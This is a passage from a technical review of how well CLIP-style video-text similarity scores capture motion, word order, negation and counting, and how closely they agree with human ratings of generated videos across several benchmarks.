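This isn't true of every dataset. *Tell Me What Happened* (2022), which presents a model that completes videos from written instructions, compared the same two approaches when adapting CLIP as an evaluator. A network that processed the frames in order matched instructions to videos better overall than averaging did. Some of the gain may have come from the extra trainable layers, but order may also matter more for instructions, since they tend to describe what should happen next.

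Wang and colleagues tried to get motion into InternVid. They found 5.1 million of its videos by searching for about 6,100 action phrases, and discarded clips that were nearly still. But the captions come from image models that describe individual frames, and a single frame of a half-open door doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing. One model captions the middle frame. Another captions a series of frames, and a language model summarises those captions.

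For the coarser of the two descriptions, Wang and colleagues captioned only the middle frame, citing the single-frame bias study as justification. A weakness that researchers had found in earlier datasets thus became an assumption in building a new one. The language model's summaries can still convey some of the order of events. In an example from an earlier version of *InternVid* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), the model combined captions of separate frames into a description of someone cooking, setting a table and putting food in a basket.

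Captioning clips from several frames improved retrieval. A smaller ViCLIP trained on 2 million clips captioned from the middle frame alone ranked the right video first for 21.7% of MSR-VTT captions, compared with 31.8% when it was trained on the combined captions. In another test, training on captions from VideoChat, a model that takes the whole video as input, gave worse results than training on the combined captions (33.9% against 38.6%). VideoChat's captions may have been poor, or they may have contained details that don't improve scores on retrieval benchmarks.

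The filter used to choose training clips for the best version of ViCLIP adds to the problem. Wang and colleagues removed clips shorter than one second or longer than two minutes, used ordinary CLIP to score one random frame of each remaining clip against its caption, and kept the top 30%. Clips whose captions describe something visible only over several frames are more likely to fail this test, even though ViCLIP was meant to improve on single-frame scoring.

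They also limited how many clips came from the same video. Such clips often have similar captions, which the contrastive loss wrongly treats as mismatches. Retrieval on MSR-VTT improved from 36.4% to 41.5%. But the limit may also remove clips that show the same people in the same room doing different things, and comparing those clips could force a model to learn motion.

Newer models still use this filtered set. *MobileViCLIP* (2025) trained a smaller video-text model for phones on it, with the same kind of contrastive loss. *Advancing Video-Text Pretraining with Multi-View Captions* (2026) wrote new captions for the same 10 million clips. Better captions could describe the motion in those clips more fully, but the set would still lack the clips that the single-frame filter removed.

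## What the encoders can and cannot tell apart

An encoder might learn something about motion and word order even from training data that seldom requires it. To test this, researchers change one detail of a caption or video and check whether the correct pair still gets the higher similarity score. Everything else stays the same, so an encoder that misses the detail does no better than chance.

### Same words in a different order

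*Winoground* (2022) set the pattern for such tests with still pictures. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text test if each picture has a higher similarity with its own caption than with the other caption. It passes the image test if each caption has a higher similarity with its own picture than with the other picture. The group score is the share of items on which it passes both tests.

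Guessing passes the text test 25% of the time, because the test requires two correct choices between two options. The same is true of the image test. To pass both, a model has to give both correct pairs higher similarities than either wrong pair. If the four similarities are random, the two highest are equally likely to be any of six combinations, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%.

A model can also do worse than chance. Suppose it gives these similarities, with the correct pairs on the diagonal:

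| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Caption 2 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, so the model passes the text test. But picture 1 scores higher than picture 2 with both captions, so the model fails the image test and the group test.

On 28 items with symbolic pictures, CLIP passed the text test 39% of the time and the image test 4% of the time, while people passed them 96% and 93% of the time. On 23 items whose two pictures came from the same series, CLIP passed the text test 9% of the time and never passed the image test. The image test matters more for text-to-video models, because a judge usually compares different videos for one prompt.

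Some of these failures have causes other than word order. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) found that 19.5% of the test's items need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text, according to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023). CLIP's low scores are therefore weaker evidence about grammar than they first seem.

Video models have similar trouble with who does what to whom. *VITATECS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 13,000 pairs of captions for real videos. One caption in each pair is true, and the other is a copy in which a language model changed one aspect of what happens. When the copy swapped the people or objects in an action, six video-text models scored the true caption higher in 59% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% for chance and 98% for people.

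### Why a bag of words is enough

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced ARO (attribution, relation and order), a larger test that uses still images. It checks whether a model can match properties to the right objects ("a red cup on a blue table" against "a blue cup on a red table"), get relations the right way round and detect scrambled word order. A bag of words is the words of a text without their order.

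A text encoder that only added up one vector per word could not tell "a dog chases a cat" from "a cat chases a dog", because both would get the same embedding. It could still do very well in contrastive training. Even a CLIP batch of 32,768 captions will hardly ever contain two with the same words in a different order, so an encoder that also understood grammar would have almost no advantage. *Test of Time* (Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek, 2023) suggests that video models can ignore the order of events for the same reason.

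CLIP's scores fit this account. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared the scores CLIP gave texts when paired with the right picture and with a wrong picture that shared some of the content. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily. Shared food words raised the score of the right picture by 0.042 and the score of the wrong one by 0.050.

CLIP's text encoder marks each word's position, so it isn't literally a bag of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes CLIP's bag-of-words behavior to the comparison between text and picture. Each encoder's embeddings may record which object is red, but the similarity score can reflect this only if both encoders record it in matching ways.

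### Negation and counting

A score that treats the prompt as a bag of words can be higher for videos that show the opposite of what the prompt describes. For the prompt "a street with no cars", the word "cars" may raise the score of a video full of cars.

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, which tests whether models understand negation, using two tasks. In the retrieval task, a model searches for pictures or videos with queries such as "a picture of a dog but not on grass". In the multiple-choice task, it must pick the right description from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

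*Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (Bagad and Zisserman, 2025) reports that on MSR-VTT, CLIP placed the right video among its first five for 50.6% of ordinary queries and 45.8% of negated ones. Chance is 0.5%, because there are 1,000 videos. The drop is modest, but the task is lenient. If a query asks for a dog that is not on grass, a model that ignores "not" can still find the right video by matching "dog", and the word "grass" does harm only if it moves enough wrong videos ahead to push the right one out of the first five.

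*ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023) tests counting with videos of repeated actions. The true caption might say that someone lifts weights exactly two times, and the false one five. In the harder version, the small numbers appear mostly in the false captions, so a model that favours "two" because the word was more common in its training data will do badly.

*ViLMA* also covers changes of state, such as folding and unfolding paper, and movement towards or away from the camera. Before each main test, a simpler one checks whether the model recognises the objects or the action. Across the benchmark, video-trained models did no better than models for still images. Their scores were much lower when a correct answer counted only if the model had also passed the simpler test.

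### Before and after, forwards and backwards

Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek tested whether seven video-text models could distinguish the order of events in 180 very simple synthetic videos. In one video, a red circle appears and then a yellow circle. The true caption says that the red circle appears before the yellow one, and the false caption swaps the two. The models picked the true caption 46% to 52% of the time.

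The models might have failed only because the videos looked nothing like ordinary footage, so the researchers ran a control test with one event per video. Six of the seven models picked the right caption 87% to 100% of the time. CLIP4Clip scored only 49%, so its failure on the main test is weak evidence about whether it can tell the order of events.

Other tests use natural pairs of opposite actions. *Chirality in Action* (2025), or CiA, takes these from existing video collections instead of reversing clips. Bagad and Zisserman turned it into a search task. For "opening a door", a model ranks clips of doors opening or closing, and its score (mean average precision) is higher when the correct clips rank higher. RTime, a 2024 benchmark, reverses its clips and gives each reversed copy a new caption. The model has to choose between a clip and its reversed copy.

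| Test | What differs | Chance | People | Image encoders | Video-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Test of Time* | order of two events in the caption | 50 | – | – | 46 to 52 |
| *VITATECS*, all aspects | one detail of the action or event in the caption | 50 | 94.3 | BLIP 64.1 | 58.2 to 65.3 |
| CiA, SSv2 clips | action or its opposite in the video | 50 | – | CLIP 52.0 | InternVideo2 52.5 |
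| RTime | clip or its reversed copy | 50 | – | – | InternVideo2 50.0, UMT 51.2 |

Video training barely helps in these tests. The best video-trained model in *VITATECS* is 1.2 points ahead of BLIP, an image model. InternVideo2, a newer video-text model from the same line of work as ViCLIP, leads frame-averaged CLIP by 0.5 points on the SSv2 clips and by 2.3 on clips from Charades, but trails by 2.7 on clips from EPIC. Even after training on RTime's own clips, UMT did little better than chance, which casts doubt on UMTScore, the score built on it.

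InternVideo2 did learn something from video. It scored 35.7 on SSv2, against CLIP's 18.3, when the other clips showed unrelated actions instead of the opposite one. It is much better at recognising that someone is handling a door than at telling whether the door is opening or closing.

The *VITATECS* scores probably overstate how much the models use information about time. When Li and colleagues replaced the component of CLIP4Clip that processes frames sequentially with a plain average of the frames, overall accuracy rose from 65.3% to 66.8%, and accuracy on the sequence of events rose from 51.7% to 60.3%. An average has no information about frame order, so the model must have picked out some of the true captions in another way, perhaps because the false ones mentioned things that weren't visible. The sequence test has only 151 items, so some of the rise in that score may be due to chance.

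However, one result shows that the embeddings contain some information about order, though perhaps not enough to pick the right caption for a single video. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) measured how similarly video and text models arrange the same material. The similarity fell when the captions came from *VideoComp* (2025), a benchmark with reordered events, and it fell most for the video models that had matched the text models best.

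### Where the direction gets lost

The visual features contain more information about direction than the similarity scores suggest. *TrAction* (2026) reports how accurately a simple classifier separates opposite actions in SSv2 using visual features without any text, where chance is again 50%. Two image encoders reached 76.8% (SigLIP 2) and 79.7% (DINOv2), and two video encoders reached 85.7% (VideoMAE) and 85.4% (V-JEPA). Here the video encoders lead by 6 to 9 points, but they were also larger models. The classifier learns from labelled examples of both actions, whereas a similarity score relies on the prompt to specify the direction.

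*Chirality in Action* found that, even for image encoders, averaging the frame features gave noticeably worse results than keeping them in order.

Newer embedding models are better at matching direction with text. Many are built from multimodal language models, which take in pictures or video as well as text. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026), Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a strong recent example with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly between a clip and its reversed copy 62.8% of the time.

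Their measurements show why it doesn't do better still. Let t and t′ be the embeddings of "a hand pushes a cup" and "a hand pulls a cup", and let v and v′ be the embeddings of a clip of the pushing and its reversed copy. All have length 1, so multiplying two of them gives their cosine. The first text favours the right clip by t·v − t·v′, and the second favours the right clip by t′·v′ − t′·v. Together that makes

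(t − t′) · (v − v′)

This is the product of the length of the text difference, the length of the video difference, and the cosine of the angle between the two differences. Over 990 pairs, these averaged 0.669, 0.290 and 0.089. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.017, or less than 0.01 for each text. The two texts are well apart, but the clips are close together (cosine 0.951), and the small difference between the clips is almost perpendicular to the difference between the texts.

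Older text encoders can also give captions with different meanings nearly the same embedding. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of a true caption and its altered copy had an average cosine similarity of 0.958, and 0.975 when the copy changed only the order of events.

In Qwen3-VL-Embedding, information about the direction of motion is strongest in or just after the middle layers and fades towards the output, while information about appearance does not fade. The model seems to detect more about direction than it passes on to the final embedding.

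### Prompts that are too long

CLIP's limit of 77 tokens includes a marker for the start of the text and one for the end, which leaves 75 for the prompt. Take this one:

> A woman in a green coat walks along a narrow street in an old town at dusk. Rain falls on the stones, and the lights of a small bakery shine on the wet ground. A grey cat sits under a wooden bench beside the bakery door. The camera follows the woman slowly from behind while two cyclists pass her on the left and a man folds his large black umbrella. At the end, she opens the door and lets the cat in.

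The first four sentences have 70 words and five punctuation marks. Each word or mark takes at least one token, so they fill all 75 places, and software that shortens the prompt to fit removes the whole last sentence. If the prompt ended instead with "she closes the door and leaves the cat outside", the encoder would receive the same input. Any given video would therefore get the same score for both prompts, and leaving out the ending would not lower a generator's score.

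Text within the limit may not affect the score much either. *Long-CLIP* (2024) searched for pictures using longer and longer parts of detailed captions. CLIP's results improved only slowly after 20 tokens, though each extra piece should have helped it find the right picture if it used all the text. In the example, the first sentence takes up 18 tokens, so the bakery, the cat and the cyclists may all have little effect on the score.

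*Long-CLIP* also extended the limit to 248 tokens. According to *β-CLIP* (2025), it kept the first 20 position markers and stretched the other 57 to four times their number. The model then needed further training on long captions, which can make a model worse at finding pictures from short texts. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that a bias towards early words and summary sentences persisted through long-text training, although simple changes to the training texts reduced it.

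### Errors that training cannot remove

Better training can't help with a sentence that the encoder never receives, or with an event that falls between two sampled frames. It also can't make a frame-averaged score respond to frame order.

Scoring with a single cosine also limits what an encoder can tell apart. *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (2023) proves that no CLIP-like model can correctly represent plain descriptions, "not", "and" and "or" all at once. In the extreme case where every true description must have a cosine of 1 with its picture, the embeddings of "a dog" and "a cat" would both have to point the same way as a picture of a dog and a cat, and so the same way as each other. A picture of a dog alone would then match "a cat" perfectly.

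A judge, however, only has to score a faithful video higher than an unfaithful one for the same prompt, which doesn't require complete logic. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) sets out what an embedding space would need for this kind of task, such as different embeddings for pictures of the same objects in different positions. The paper concludes that CLIP falls short but that the problem can be fixed.

Most of the errors in the tests above are fixable. CLIP's text encoder can use word order and ViCLIP's video encoder can compare frames, so their design doesn't prevent them from distinguishing a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

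### Training on near misses

The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, meaning wrong pairs that differ from the right one only in the detail the model should learn. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAL-X*, make them by editing videos and captions together. They join clip A to clip B in both orders, for example, and write a matching caption for each. Part of their training loss is

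max(0, 0.2 + similarity with the wrong caption − similarity with the right caption)

The loss reaches zero only when the right caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one, so scores of 0.30 and 0.29 give a loss of 0.19. Ordinary batches almost never penalize a model this way for ignoring word order. The researchers report that their 0.4-billion-parameter model beat 7-billion-parameter models on tests of temporal understanding.

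A model may learn less from some of their edits than it seems. When they reverse a clip of a door opening, the new caption describes the opening "played backwards", but a video prompt would ask for a door that closes. A model could learn to spot reversed footage without learning to recognize a closing door.

Training on hard negatives improves accuracy on videos like those used for training, but the gains carry over unevenly to other material. Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek trained VideoCLIP with swapped events from ActivityNet, a dataset of human activity videos. Its accuracy on the order of events in other ActivityNet videos rose from 49.6% to 85.7%, but it scored only 52.5% on the synthetic circles. The two events in an ActivityNet example were 59 seconds apart on average, so the model could often rely on large changes of scene. Training on Charades-Ego, a dataset of household activities filmed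 from the actor's point of view, gave an accuracy of 68.2% on Charades-Ego videos and 85.6% on the circles.

Bagad and Zisserman's method, TARA, improves a multimodal language model's results on video without using any video in training. It trains the model on 20,000 sets of three sentences, some of which contrast opposite actions. With Tarsier 2 as the starting model, the score for opposite actions in SSv2 rose from 77.7 to 88.9. TARA also helped with negation. The trained model found the right MSR-VTT video for 65.1% of ordinary queries and 65.0% of negated ones.

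Hard-negative methods can improve CLIP's handling of fine details, but *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) notes that they often weaken its general abilities. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) found that they also make CLIP react too strongly to changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. A judge with this fault might give a video a lower score because the prompt says "ivory" instead of "white".

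Oyama and colleagues measured the loss in general retrieval on Qwen3-VL-Embedding. General retrieval is the share of ordinary captions for which the right video ranked first, averaged over six benchmarks. They compared TARA with their own method, which pushes each clip's embedding away from that of its reversed copy while keeping the embeddings close to their original values. Neither method used CiA's Charades or EPIC clips in training.

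| Model | General retrieval | RTime (chance 50) | CiA, Charades (chance 50) | CiA, EPIC (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.4 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| After TARA | 44.8 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| After the method of Oyama and colleagues | 58.4 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 75.3 |

The gains on unseen clips are large, and they come from the order of the frames, because shuffling the frames removed them. The researchers chose some settings using the test results, but a check on held-out clips picked the same ones. However, the score fell by 5.1 points when the other clips from Charades showed unrelated actions, mainly because the model confused clips with the same verb but a different object. The general benchmarks didn't show this drop.

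The gains were much smaller on *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024), which applies Winoground's rules to 500 pairs of natural videos. The captions in each pair use the same words to describe two events in opposite orders, such as a man eating and then watching TV, or the reverse. People score about 90%. Training raised the group score by 2.4 points, but the score remained below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

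## Agreement with human ratings

An encoder that confuses an opening door with a closing one can still be a useful judge. Generators may rarely show one when asked for the other, or the videos in which they do may have other faults that lower the score anyway. Researchers check how useful the scores are by comparing them with people's ratings of generated videos.

### Four models in 2023

FETV, the 2023 benchmark that introduced UMTScore, included an early comparison of this kind. Liu and colleagues took 541 of their 619 prompts from captions of real videos and wrote the other 78 about unusual scenes, such as a cat driving a car. They ran the prompts through four open models (CogVideo, Text2Video-Zero, ModelScopeT2V and ZeroScope). Three graduate students from their laboratory rated how well each video matched its prompt, on a scale of 1 to 5. The students also rated the real videos that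 the captions described, and the correlations cover real and generated videos together.

| Spearman's rho with the rated match | All prompts | Camera view | Motion direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.243 | 0.345 | 0.194 |
| CLIPScore-ft (CLIP fine-tuned on video) | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.348 |
| BLIPScore (the same calculation with BLIP) | 0.322 | 0.394 | 0.305 |
| UMTScore | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.476 |
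| One person with another | 0.719 | 0.595 | 0.747 |

CLIPScore agreed most with human ratings on camera view, which is often visible in a single frame, and least on motion direction. Its correlation on motion direction was still above zero, which is odd because a score averaged over frames doesn't depend on their order. The score probably reflected other differences between the videos, such as whether the requested objects appeared.

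UMTScore's higher figure for motion direction, 0.476, is also suspect. UMT did little better than chance at telling clips from their reversed copies, so it probably didn't reach that figure by recognising which way things moved.

Among the four models, human raters put ModelScopeT2V first for matching the prompt, followed by ZeroScope, Text2Video-Zero and CogVideo. UMTScore produced the same order, but CLIPScore, CLIPScore-ft and BLIPScore did not. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so UMTScore's match was probably not luck, but four models are a small sample to generalise from.

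### What tau means in pairs

The similarity scores agreed less well with people in a later comparison on newer models. In *ETVA*, Guan, Lai and colleagues (2025) ran 105 prompts through 15 models, including Sora, Kling 1.5 and HunyuanVideo. Five people rated each of the 1,575 videos from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The paper mainly presents a judge that answers questions about the video, and it uses the similarity scores as baselines.

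Kendall's tau is easier to interpret when converted to a share of pairs. If there are no ties, the score and human raters order (1 + tau) / 2 of all pairs the same way.

| Score | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.103 | 0.138 | 55% |
| UMTScore | 0.176 | 0.235 | 59% |
| ViCLIP | 0.194 | 0.259 | 60% |

A coin toss would get 50%. In 100 pairs, then, CLIPScore gains about five correct answers over guessing and ViCLIP about ten. The same conversion gives roughly 59% for CLIPScore and 65% for UMTScore in FETV, where two people agreed on about 79% of pairs. (Liu and colleagues used a version of tau that handles ties differently, so these shares are approximate.)

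Training on video improved agreement with human ratings. ViCLIP had a higher Spearman's rho than CLIPScore in nine of ETVA's ten prompt categories, all except colour. But even on prompts about actions, where a video model should have the clearest advantage, its rho was only 0.242, compared with 0.136 for CLIPScore.

One of Guan and colleagues' examples is the prompt "Water is slowly pouring out of glass cup in the space station". A human rater preferred the video in which the water behaved as it would in weightlessness. CLIPScore was higher for another video, which also showed a cup and water but with incorrect physics.

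If a correlation pools all 1,575 videos, however, only 11,025 of the roughly 1.24 million pairs (0.9%) are two videos for the same prompt. In the rest, the videos are for different prompts, so the question is, for example, whether a clip of three owls on a branch matches its prompt better than a clip of the cup in the space station matches its own. Someone choosing between two generators doesn't need to know that. Similarity scores are also likely to do badly on such pairs, because the wording of a prompt raises or lowers the score of every video made for it. ViCLIP may therefore be right more than 60% of the time when it compares videos for the same prompt.

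### Quality measures that ignore the prompt

*LOVE* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings for 58,500 videos from 30 models. Fifteen people rated each video for perceptual quality and for correspondence, meaning how well it matched the prompt. The researchers then tested dozens of automatic measures on 9,000 of the videos, made by all 30 models from the same 300 prompts.

VBench's overall consistency, the ViCLIP score in this test, had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with rated correspondence. NIQE, which compares simple statistics of an image with those of undistorted photographs, reached 0.43 without using the prompt.

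| Measure | Uses the prompt? | Single videos, Spearman | Single videos, Pearson | 30 models, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Yes | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Overall consistency (ViCLIP) | Yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| NIQE | No | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| VBench's aesthetic quality | No | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FAST-VQA, a trained video-quality model | No | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

On single videos, NIQE is ahead of ViCLIP by rank correlation but behind it by Pearson's correlation. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the differences instead of the ranks, so a few extreme values can change it a lot. Aesthetic quality and FAST-VQA, which also ignore the prompt, are ahead of ViCLIP on both coefficients, so NIQE is not the only metric of this kind that agrees with human ratings better than ViCLIP does.

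The study also includes a cruder test, in which raters judged whether each video did what the prompt asked, yes or no, and the majority answer counted. Averaged over the 30 models, the answer was yes for about 62% of videos. Wang and colleagues converted each automatic score to a yes or no by sorting the videos into two clusters. CLIPScore then agreed with the raters 58.3% of the time and ViCLIP 62.0%. Answering yes every time would have done about as well as ViCLIP and better than CLIPScore. The clustering may partly explain these results, since a better cut-off could have raised agreement.

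### Why picture quality predicts the match

The 30 models range from LWM, an early open model, to Sora and Kling. Models that make sharper and more stable videos also tend to follow prompts better. Across the 30 models, the published average human ratings for quality and for correspondence to the prompt have a Spearman correlation of 0.90. On a scale of 100, LWM came last on both, with 27 for quality and 31 for correspondence, while Pixverse came second on both, with 64 and 60. A measure that scores Pixverse's videos above LWM's will therefore correlate with the correspondence ratings, whether or not it uses the prompt.

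The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a measure is useless for comparing two videos by the same model, so that all of its correlation comes from differences between models. Its Pearson correlation over all the videos together is then

r(all videos) = r(model averages) × √(share of its variance between models × share of the ratings' variance between models)

If the model averages correlate at 0.8 and both shares are one half, the resulting correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The prompt-blind measures had about the same correlation, though the actual shares may differ.

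Pooling also hurts similarity scores, because a prompt's wording affects them. In this invented example, a strong and a weak model both make one clip for each of two prompts, and the second prompt's wording happens to raise CLIP scores.

| Clip | Rated match | Similarity | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, strong model | 80 | 0.27 | 70 |
| Prompt 1, weak model | 50 | 0.26 | 41 |
| Prompt 2, strong model | 70 | 0.33 | 72 |
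| Prompt 2, weak model | 40 | 0.32 | 39 |

The similarity score is higher for the better clip under both prompts, which is all a judge has to do. But across all six pairs of clips, it ranks three correctly and three incorrectly, so its tau is 0. The quality measure ranks five of the six correctly, so its tau is 0.67.

Comparing clips only within each prompt removes this penalty, and the similarity score then ranks both pairs correctly. But the quality measure does too, because the strong model made the better match each time. Testing whether a measure uses the prompt at all requires clips that look equally good but differ in what they show, so that picture quality can't be used to pick the better match. An example is two clips by one model, only one of which includes the cat that the prompt asked for.

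Ratings of visual quality and text correspondence are linked partly because some flaws lower both. For example, a dog that dissolves into the sand is ugly and also a poor match for "a dog on a beach". Raters may also have given a video a lower correspondence score because they disliked how it looked.

The link is weaker among good models. The correlation between the human averages for quality and correspondence drops from 0.90 to 0.55 for the 12 models that Wang and colleagues treat as closed, which are also the 12 best in their overall ranking. Jimeng has the highest quality of the 12 but is only sixth for correspondence, while Vidu 1.5 has the lowest quality and is fifth for correspondence. Someone who used NIQE to choose which of these models follows prompts best could easily pick the wrong one.

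LOVE also evaluates CLIP-style models fine-tuned on people's choices between images. One of them, HPSv2, had a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings of video-text correspondence on single videos, more than twice CLIPScore's. But its correlation with ratings of perceptual quality was higher, at 0.54, so some of the improvement over CLIPScore probably comes from measuring how good the video looks.

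### Rankings of whole models

Averaging the similarity scores over 300 prompts did not noticeably improve their agreement with human ratings, although it should remove most of the random error in single videos. The effect of wording also cancels out, because every model received the same prompts. CLIPScore's correlation with the human ranking of the 30 models was 0.14, lower than its 0.23 on single videos, and ViCLIP's was almost the same at both levels. With 30 models, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.19, so 0.14 is indistinguishable from zero and 0.32 is barely distinguishable, if at all.

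Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. CLIPScore must overrate some models' videos across many prompts, relative to human ratings. Several of the older generators may have benefited because they are built on Stable Diffusion, which encodes prompts with CLIP's own text encoder. Such a bias would distort CLIPScore comparisons between old and new models.

The Pearson correlations for the 30 models are higher, at 0.38 for CLIPScore and 0.54 for ViCLIP. LWM and ZeroScope have average correspondence ratings of 31 and 35, well below every other model. Two outliers like these can raise a Pearson correlation considerably, so the scores may identify a very poor model but be of little use for ranking the others.

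Studies with only a few models are too small to show whether video-text similarity scores agree with human ratings. With three models, Spearman's rho can take only four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1), and a random ranking gives 0.5 or higher half the time.

### Comparisons within one prompt

*SLVMEval* avoids the problem of unequal models by pairing real videos with damaged ones. People chose the better video in 84.7% to 96.8% of pairs, depending on the fault, which is equivalent to a tau of 0.69 to 0.94. The automatic systems, which included CLIPScore and judges based on GPT-5, were less accurate than people on nine of the ten kinds of fault. The gap was especially large for faults that affected the order of events or the match with the prompt. Nearly all the systems became less accurate as the videos got longer.

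The human figures are high partly because five crowd workers inspected every pair beforehand, and the researchers discarded a pair if any of the five thought the fault was missing. This filtering suits a test of minimum competence, but the results don't show how well a score handles the small differences between two good generated videos.

*CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used newer generators and recruited 45 people from nine countries, each a national and resident of the country they judged. Each person ranked sets of three videos, made from the same prompt by Veo 3.1 Fast, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2, according to how faithfully they showed the culture. CLIPScore, calculated from a single frame of each video, had a correlation of −0.22 with these judgments (p = 0.06).

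The p-value means that if there were no relationship, a correlation this far from zero would still turn up about 6% of the time. It also implies a sample of about 75 videos, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.43 to 0.01. The result is therefore weak evidence that CLIPScore ranks videos backwards, but better evidence that it isn't of much use for ranking them, since even a modest positive correlation such as 0.2 lies well outside the interval.

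Cultural faithfulness is also narrower than prompt fidelity. Rani and colleagues give the example of a video that shows a handshake where an Indian greeting calls for a Namaste, with folded hands and a bow. People from India would notice the mistake at once, but CLIP has little to compare the handshake with if the prompt only asks for Indian colleagues greeting each other, without specifying the gesture.

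### A model's verdict as the reference

In *When Cultures Move*, another study of culture in generated video, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much higher correlations. They made 972 videos with a single generator, CogVideoX-5B, from prompts such as "an American person eating dumplings at Bran Castle". They compared the frames with separate short sentences about the person, the action and the place, rather than with the whole prompt. The sentence about the place, for example, was "This image shows" followed by the name of a landmark and its country. They then averaged each sentence's CLIP similarity over five frames.

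| What the sentence describes | Pearson correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| Action | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Location | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| Overall ("This image belongs to" a country) | near zero |

The ranges cover four versions of the prompts: the original and three kinds of rewriting by language models. However, the reference ratings, from 1 to 5, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, and no people rated the videos. The model received only the middle one of the five frames.

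These figures therefore show that CLIP and Gemini often agree about what is in a picture, but not that either agrees with people. Two models that learned from similar internet pictures may share some mistakes. The figures also can't show anything about motion, because Gemini judged only a single frame, even for a dance.

Still, the result is plausible for content that a single frame can show. All the videos came from one generator, so a gap between good and bad models can't explain the correlations. CLIP is also probably better at checking one short statement about a landmark than at judging a whole prompt with a person, an action and a place. This would need testing against human raters. The near-zero correlation for the vague sentence about a country suggests the choice of statement matters a lot.

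### Noisy raters and narrow ranges

Human ratings contain errors too, and even a perfect score can't correlate perfectly with a noisy reference. In FETV, two raters had an average correlation of 0.72. That figure isn't the upper limit for an automatic score, because the score is compared with the average of three raters, which is more reliable than any one of them. A standard formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

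k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 3 and r = 0.72, this is 2.16 / 2.44 = 0.89. A perfect score could then reach a correlation of about √0.89, or 0.94. Correcting for noise raises CLIPScore from 0.243 to only 0.26 and UMTScore from 0.425 to 0.45. The formula is meant for Pearson correlations, so this is a rough estimate. Noise should matter even less in LOVE, which had 15 raters per video.

A narrow range of ratings can lower a correlation much more. If a score and the ratings have a correlation of r, and one then keeps only videos whose ratings vary u times as much as before, the new correlation is about

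r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

In *When Cultures Move*, CLIP's scores for location had a correlation of 0.71 with Gemini's ratings on the original prompts and 0.40 to 0.52 on the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rewritten prompts added cultural details that CLIP can't detect. But the rewriting also raised Gemini's average rating for location from 2.86 to as much as 4.43 out of 5, which leaves less room for the ratings to vary. If their spread was halved, the range-restriction formula predicts that the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.45 even if CLIP recognised locations just as well as before.

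In FETV, UMTScore agreed with people better on prompts about quantity and motion direction than on prompts about colour and camera view, even though the first two are harder for generators. Liu and colleagues offered a similar explanation. They suspected that the four models were about equally good at the easy prompts, which left little difference to detect.

LOVE shows the same effect on rankings of models, though for picture quality. VBench's aesthetic quality score correlated at 0.77 with the human ranking of all 30 models by perceptual quality, but at only 0.27 with the ranking of just the 12 closed models. Developers today mostly compare strong models with each other, so correlations from studies that include much weaker models probably overstate the agreement they would see. Including real videos, as FETV did, widens the range in the same way.

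### Testing one's own metric

UMTScore had a correlation of 0.425 with human ratings in FETV, the study by Liu and colleagues that introduced it, and 0.235 when Guan and colleagues tested it. CLIPScore, which Liu and colleagues did not develop, fell by nearly the same proportion, from 0.243 to 0.138. The different videos and raters therefore seem to explain most of UMTScore's drop, rather than an easy test in FETV. UMTScore did have one advantage there, because its model was fine-tuned on MSR-VTT, which also supplied some of the prompts and real videos.

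Rani and colleagues report correlations with human judgments for three parts of their own score: 0.25 for behaviour (p = 0.045), 0.21 for identity and 0.04 for context. They emphasise the highest, for behaviour. They also tested three rival measures, making six correlations in total. If the tests were independent and none of the six measures were related to the human judgments, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

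Wang and colleagues' evaluator, also called LOVE, is a multimodal language model fine-tuned on 49,500 of their rated videos. On the test videos, its scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human ratings of video-text correspondence, compared with 0.23 for CLIPScore. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that they fine-tuned on the same ratings, reached 0.74, so most of LOVE's advantage over CLIPScore seems to come from using a stronger type of model and training it on these ratings, and little from its particular design.

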